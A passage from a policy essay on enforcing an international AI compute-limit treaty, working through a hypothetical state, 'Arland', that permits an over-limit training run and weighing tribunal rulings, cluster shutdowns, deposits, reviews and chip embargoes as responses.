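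10^25 ÷ (20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 1.26 × 10^6 seconds, or about 15 days

and would finish after about 44. A rival government notices the cluster's electricity use and complains on day 20. On day 30 a tribunal finds that Arland allowed the run, because its regulator had the same electricity readings and did nothing. By then the company has used twice the permitted amount of computing, and it needs two more weeks to finish the model.

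Ten days is very quick for a ruling, so this is a generous test of what a tribunal could do.

### Six responses

The speeds in the table are rough judgements based on how states have treated similar court orders and on the deadlines in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

| Response | Who must act | How soon | Can others check it? | Harm it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from a deposit | The bank or treaty body holding the money | Days | Yes | None from this run, perhaps a later breach |
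| Public disclosure | The tribunal for its findings, Arland for further details | The same day for the findings | Only partly, since Arland could leave things out | Other states being caught unprepared |
| Wider inspection | The regulator and the company | A day or two | A refusal is obvious, a hidden room is not | Other secret runs |
| Shutting the cluster | The regulator, and perhaps a judge | Hours, if the law allows it | Yes, with inspectors and power meters | The last third of the training |
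| A new licensing law | The legislature | Months or years | The text, but not easily its enforcement | Later runs by other companies |
| Prosecution of officials | Prosecutors and judges | Years | Yes, once there is a verdict | Perhaps later neglect by officials |

Payment is the easiest response to obtain and does the least good. Only shutting down the cluster stops the company from finishing the model there. This is physically simple because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, an operator can cut the power to every chip in a monitored facility from a single point. They did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which would be the hard part in Arland. The company might sue, or ministers might want the model themselves. Inspectors would also have to look for copies, since the company could take its partly trained model to another site and continue training it.

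The draft by Scher and colleagues requires both the accused state and the state that asked for an inspection to approve the inspectors, so Arland could use up several of the remaining days by objecting to names. The draft provides for lists of approved inspectors, which would help if members agreed on them before any dispute.

The tribunal could publish the run's size, dates and location on its own, but it would need to be careful about disclosing details of the training method, which might help others copy it.

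A licensing law and prosecutions would both come too late for this run. Canada took more than five months to change its patent law after a trade ruling it had little reason to resist. States complete orders to prosecute less often than any other kind, and Arland's officials could say they did what their ministers wanted.

### What to settle before a breach

Arland's government controls most of the useful responses and may not want to use any of them, but the agreement can leave it fewer decisions to make on day 30. Research on AI treaties offers limited help with this because much of it concerns detection. Scher and Thiergart's report on verification, for example, leaves out enforcement.

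The table grades the evidence for six design choices. "Supported" means researchers have measured the effect of something very similar, "inferred" means the choice follows from evidence about something related, and "speculative" means the choice rests mainly on argument.

| Design choice | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pass domestic law before the treaty takes effect | Inferred | Legislatures delay compliance, but nobody has compared treaties that required the law first with those that did not |
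| Name the agency that must act | Inferred | States most often carry out orders that the executive can handle alone, but no study tests naming an agency |
| Write checkable steps with dates | Supported for the steps, inferred for the dates | States carry out clear orders somewhat more often, but no study isolates deadlines |
| Hold deposits in advance | Supported for collecting money, speculative for preventing a breach | Secured accounts have paid claims against unwilling states |
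| Schedule regular reviews open to outside information | Supported where campaigners are free, speculative elsewhere | Supervision hearings had little effect where civil society was weak |
| Set interim responses that need no consent from the accused state | Speculative | There are few precedents, and none for AI |

Arland's law would have to let the regulator switch off a cluster at once and require companies to report large training runs. It should also send any appeal to a named court with a short deadline, and keep the cluster off in the meantime. Otherwise the company could finish training while the appeal was pending. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes a domestic agency in each state responsible for penalising banned research. The Pew Center's *Promoting Meaningful Compliance with Climate Change Commitments* similarly recommends national compliance systems, because concern for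 sovereignty has usually kept international ones weak. A stricter rule would admit a state to the agreement only once its law was in force.

The drawback is that an agreement that waits for the US Congress might take effect only after the models it was meant to prevent have been built. Governments could instead begin under existing executive powers, like those the United States used for its June order to Anthropic, and lose the benefits of membership if they had not passed the law by a fixed date. This is a compromise, since the next president could drop the executive measures before Congress acted.

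Naming the regulator in the agreement also makes it easier to assign blame. Baker and colleagues ask how an international inspector could tell whether a cloud company or its customer was responsible for a breach, and whether the government was behind it. They suggest relying on reporting duties, because the cloud company and the host government should notice a violation before outsiders do. If Arland's regulator had to pass on unusual electricity readings within two days, failing to do so would itself be a breach, and the tribunal would not need to establish what ministers knew.

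The order should then tell the regulator exactly what to do. An instruction to "take all appropriate measures" would give Arland two weeks of argument about which measures were appropriate. A better order might read:

- By noon on day 31, cut the power to the cluster and let inspectors read the meters.
- By day 32, give inspectors the training logs and a list of everyone who holds a copy of the model.
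- By day 35, place all copies in storage that inspectors have sealed.
- By day 60, report on every other cluster of more than 1,000 chips.

The order would also have to prohibit continuing the training run elsewhere. Colombia relied on what the judges had left out when it kept its navy in Nicaragua's waters, and a company could similarly move the run to a building the tribunal had not named.

Druzin (2016), in *The Parched Earth of Cooperation*, suggested that governments joining an environmental treaty deposit money with an international body and forfeit it if they break their commitments. Druzin puts less weight on the penalty than on the assurance the deposit gives other members. They have some reason to believe that a government with money at risk will comply, which makes it safer for them to comply too. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements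 using a deposit-refund system*, says that a penalty must be large enough to deter and that states must believe it will be imposed. A deposit is more credible than a fine because the government has already paid the money.

In laboratory games modelled on such treaties, refundable deposits produced almost full cooperation when the agreement required every player to join, but worked much less well when it could start with only some of them. An AI agreement that requires both the United States and China is closer to the first kind of game, though the stakes are hardly comparable.

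The deposit could be chips instead of money. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines ways the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One is to house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Arland could do the same under a treaty.

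Reviews would give Arland's officials a regular date to account for its large clusters. The benefit of the Inter-American hearings seemed to last only about a year, which suggests holding reviews often, although no study has tested how often. Electricity companies, chip sellers, researchers and whistleblowers should be able to send in evidence. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as an unusual rise in computing use or AI systems doing more AI research on their own. Developers would slow or pause specified work when the signs appeared. With such signs agreed, a review on day 10 might have caught Arland's run while it was still below the limit. If Arland had no free press or independent researchers, the evidence would have to come from other governments' spies, who might not want to reveal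 how they got it.

### Responses that need no consent

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed UN sanctions to be restored without the risk of a veto. Patell and Guest explain that any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious failure to comply, and sanctions would then return unless the council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop them. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China rejected the move. The procedure did not produce compliance, and Iran has still not let inspectors back into the bombed enrichment plants.

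An AI agreement could use the same default. The tribunal's finding would freeze Arland's deposit, stop deliveries of new chips and suspend its use of chips held abroad. These measures would last ten days unless the tribunal renewed them, and Arland could end them sooner by shutting the cluster and admitting inspectors. They would start without a vote by any political body, so neither Arland nor a friendly great power could prevent them.

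None of this would physically stop the run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests using chips that either need a licence to operate, which an enforcement body could revoke, or switch themselves off above a computing cap. Such chips could end the run without help from anyone in Arland. But the 20,000 existing chips would not have these features, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one advanced form of hardware control might take several years to develop.

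### When a penalty becomes a price

Arland's ministers might decide that the model was worth losing the deposit. The United States has already turned one AI restriction into a charge. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Trump administration let the American companies Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The president had first asked for 20%. The United States was relaxing its own rule, not paying to break a treaty, but the deal shows how a security ban can become a negotiation over money.

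The agreement can reduce this danger by making clear that losing the deposit does not release Arland from its obligations. Arland would still have to shut down the cluster and surrender the model, and it would have to pay a new, larger deposit before its other benefits resumed.

The amount is a harder problem. Suppose a government compares only money, and *G* is what it expects to gain by cheating, *D* is the deposit and *p* is the chance of losing it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

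*p* × *D* > *G*, or *D* > *G* ÷ *p*

If the finished model were worth $20 billion to Arland and the chance of losing the deposit were one in four, the deposit would have to exceed $80 billion. That is eighty times the opening balance of the account that secured American claims against Iran.

Patell and Guest worry that even a deposit that is very large by today's standards could look trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. They mention deposits that grow with the economy, or deposits of things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. But a government probably would not give up a decisive military lead to recover artefacts. Chips are a better deposit because a government that cheated would want them for the AI project that broke the agreement. They can also stay abroad indefinitely, whereas money would eventually be returned, and a government could wait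 for that before cheating. But a state that was confident in its new weapons might try to take the chips by force. The host country could destroy them first if it saw the attack coming.

A deposit is therefore better suited to late reports and other small breaches than to a race for a decisive advantage. It could still serve part of Druzin's purpose, since a government's refusal to pay even a modest deposit would be a warning to the others.

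### False alarms

Automatic responses can punish a state that has done nothing wrong, and this could happen often even with good monitoring. Suppose members carry out 1,000 large training runs a year, five of which break the rules. Monitors flag 95% of the illegal runs and 1% of the legal ones. They would flag about five illegal runs and ten legal ones, so two-thirds of the alarms would be false. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever violations are rare. A rival might also fake evidence of a violation.

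Patell and Guest see a dilemma in letting anyone override the response. A powerful state may use the override to escape it, but without an override there is no protection against a disastrous mistake.

A partial solution is to match the response to the evidence. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues list steps that range from requesting clarification, to a focused investigation and closer monitoring, to a temporary pause or a partial penalty. In Arland's case, the electricity readings alone would justify questions and a visit. The tribunal's finding, or a refusal to let inspectors in, would justify a pause. The agreement should not allow irreversible steps, such as destroying chips, until Arland has had a full hearing.

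A mistaken pause need not be very expensive. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price for H100s, Arland's cluster is worth roughly $625 million. If chips last four years, ten idle days waste about $4 million of their value. The company could be repaid that amount from the agreement's budget, but not any advantage it might have lost to competitors. A mistaken air strike, carried out under the draft treaty's provision for such strikes, would be much harder to make up for.

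### Joining and staying

Arland might decline to join on these terms. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* finds that strong enforcement is unlikely to be feasible if all the main polluters have to agree to it, because countries that doubt their own ability to comply will resist. In the talks on the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, the United States, Canada and the European Union supported enforcement, apparently because each expected it to be used against other countries. Canada later withdrew from the treaty.

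The article recommends that willing countries agree on enforcement first and bring in reluctant ones later. This would be difficult with AI because an agreement needs the United States and China from the start, and each would know that the other had designed the penalties with it in mind.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling to obtain a deal that restrains both countries. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also seem to confirm that warning, and a government that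 joined under pressure might leave as soon as the pressure eased.

Starting with milder terms is probably the better approach. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The responses could become stricter in the same way, with reports and reviews in the first year, and deposits and automatic pauses only after both powers had seen the inspections work. This would take longer, and time may be short. Both powers should also face identical terms, although the country that is behind may still think equal limits favour the leader.

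Deposits could discourage a sudden exit if the agreement kept them until the notice period had ended and inspectors had checked for earlier breaches. International courts already keep jurisdiction over what a state did before it withdrew. But any rule that makes leaving harder, including this one, also gives states a reason not to join.

### What a court adds and where it runs out

Arland will probably deny the breach, and its rival's evidence may come from spies, so the bank holding the deposit and the countries supplying chips need a finding they can defend to others. A tribunal could provide one if members appointed its judges and technical experts in advance and limited the urgent stage to whether the run exceeded the limit and whether Arland reported it. Courts can rule quickly on narrow questions. The law of the sea tribunal ordered Russia to release the *Hoshinmaru* a month after Japan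 applied.

The closest proposal for AI is the draft by Scher and colleagues, which sets a timetable of hours and days, but the process leads to a political council where the United States and China each have a veto. Those governments might be more willing to accept a panel that only established facts and left sanctions to them. Such a panel would still be useful, because a government that vetoed sanctions would be doing so after independent experts had confirmed the breach.

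A ruling can also help ministers who want to comply. Arland's government may fear its own company's model but not want to be seen giving in to a rival. It could shut down the cluster and tell voters that it was obeying a neutral tribunal whose rules also bind the rival. Canadian ministers presented a trade ruling to parliament similarly, though far less was at stake.

If Arland is a great power that badly wants the model, the ruling will probably not stop it. The main remaining deterrent is the fear that other states will respond in kind. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes agreements in which members only verify one another's conduct. Each understands that if it cheats, the others will probably stop complying too, leaving everyone in more danger. The threat is believable because rivals would be unlikely to keep complying while Arland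 moved ahead. But carrying it out would end the agreement, and the threat deters only a government that fears an unrestrained race more than it hopes to win one.

Denying Arland chips would do less damage to the agreement. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. China has been unable to replace the foreign machines. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a report that the Chinese company Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, which would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produced.

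An embargo would still come too late for a company that already had 20,000 chips and needed only two more weeks. It deters cheating over years, and only by a state that has access to chips to lose. If the United States already refused to sell China its best chips, China would have little to lose by cheating, so the agreement would have to offer access as a reward for compliance. The threat would also be much weaker against the United States, because the main suppliers are American or based in countries that depend on American protection.

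Governments may also decide not to use the power they have. In 2025 the Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting a trade truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). An embargo that began automatically when a tribunal found a violation would be harder to bargain away. But the United States would have to let a tribunal decide part of its export policy, and it is unlikely to agree to that soon, given that it disabled the WTO's appeal body by blocking appointments.
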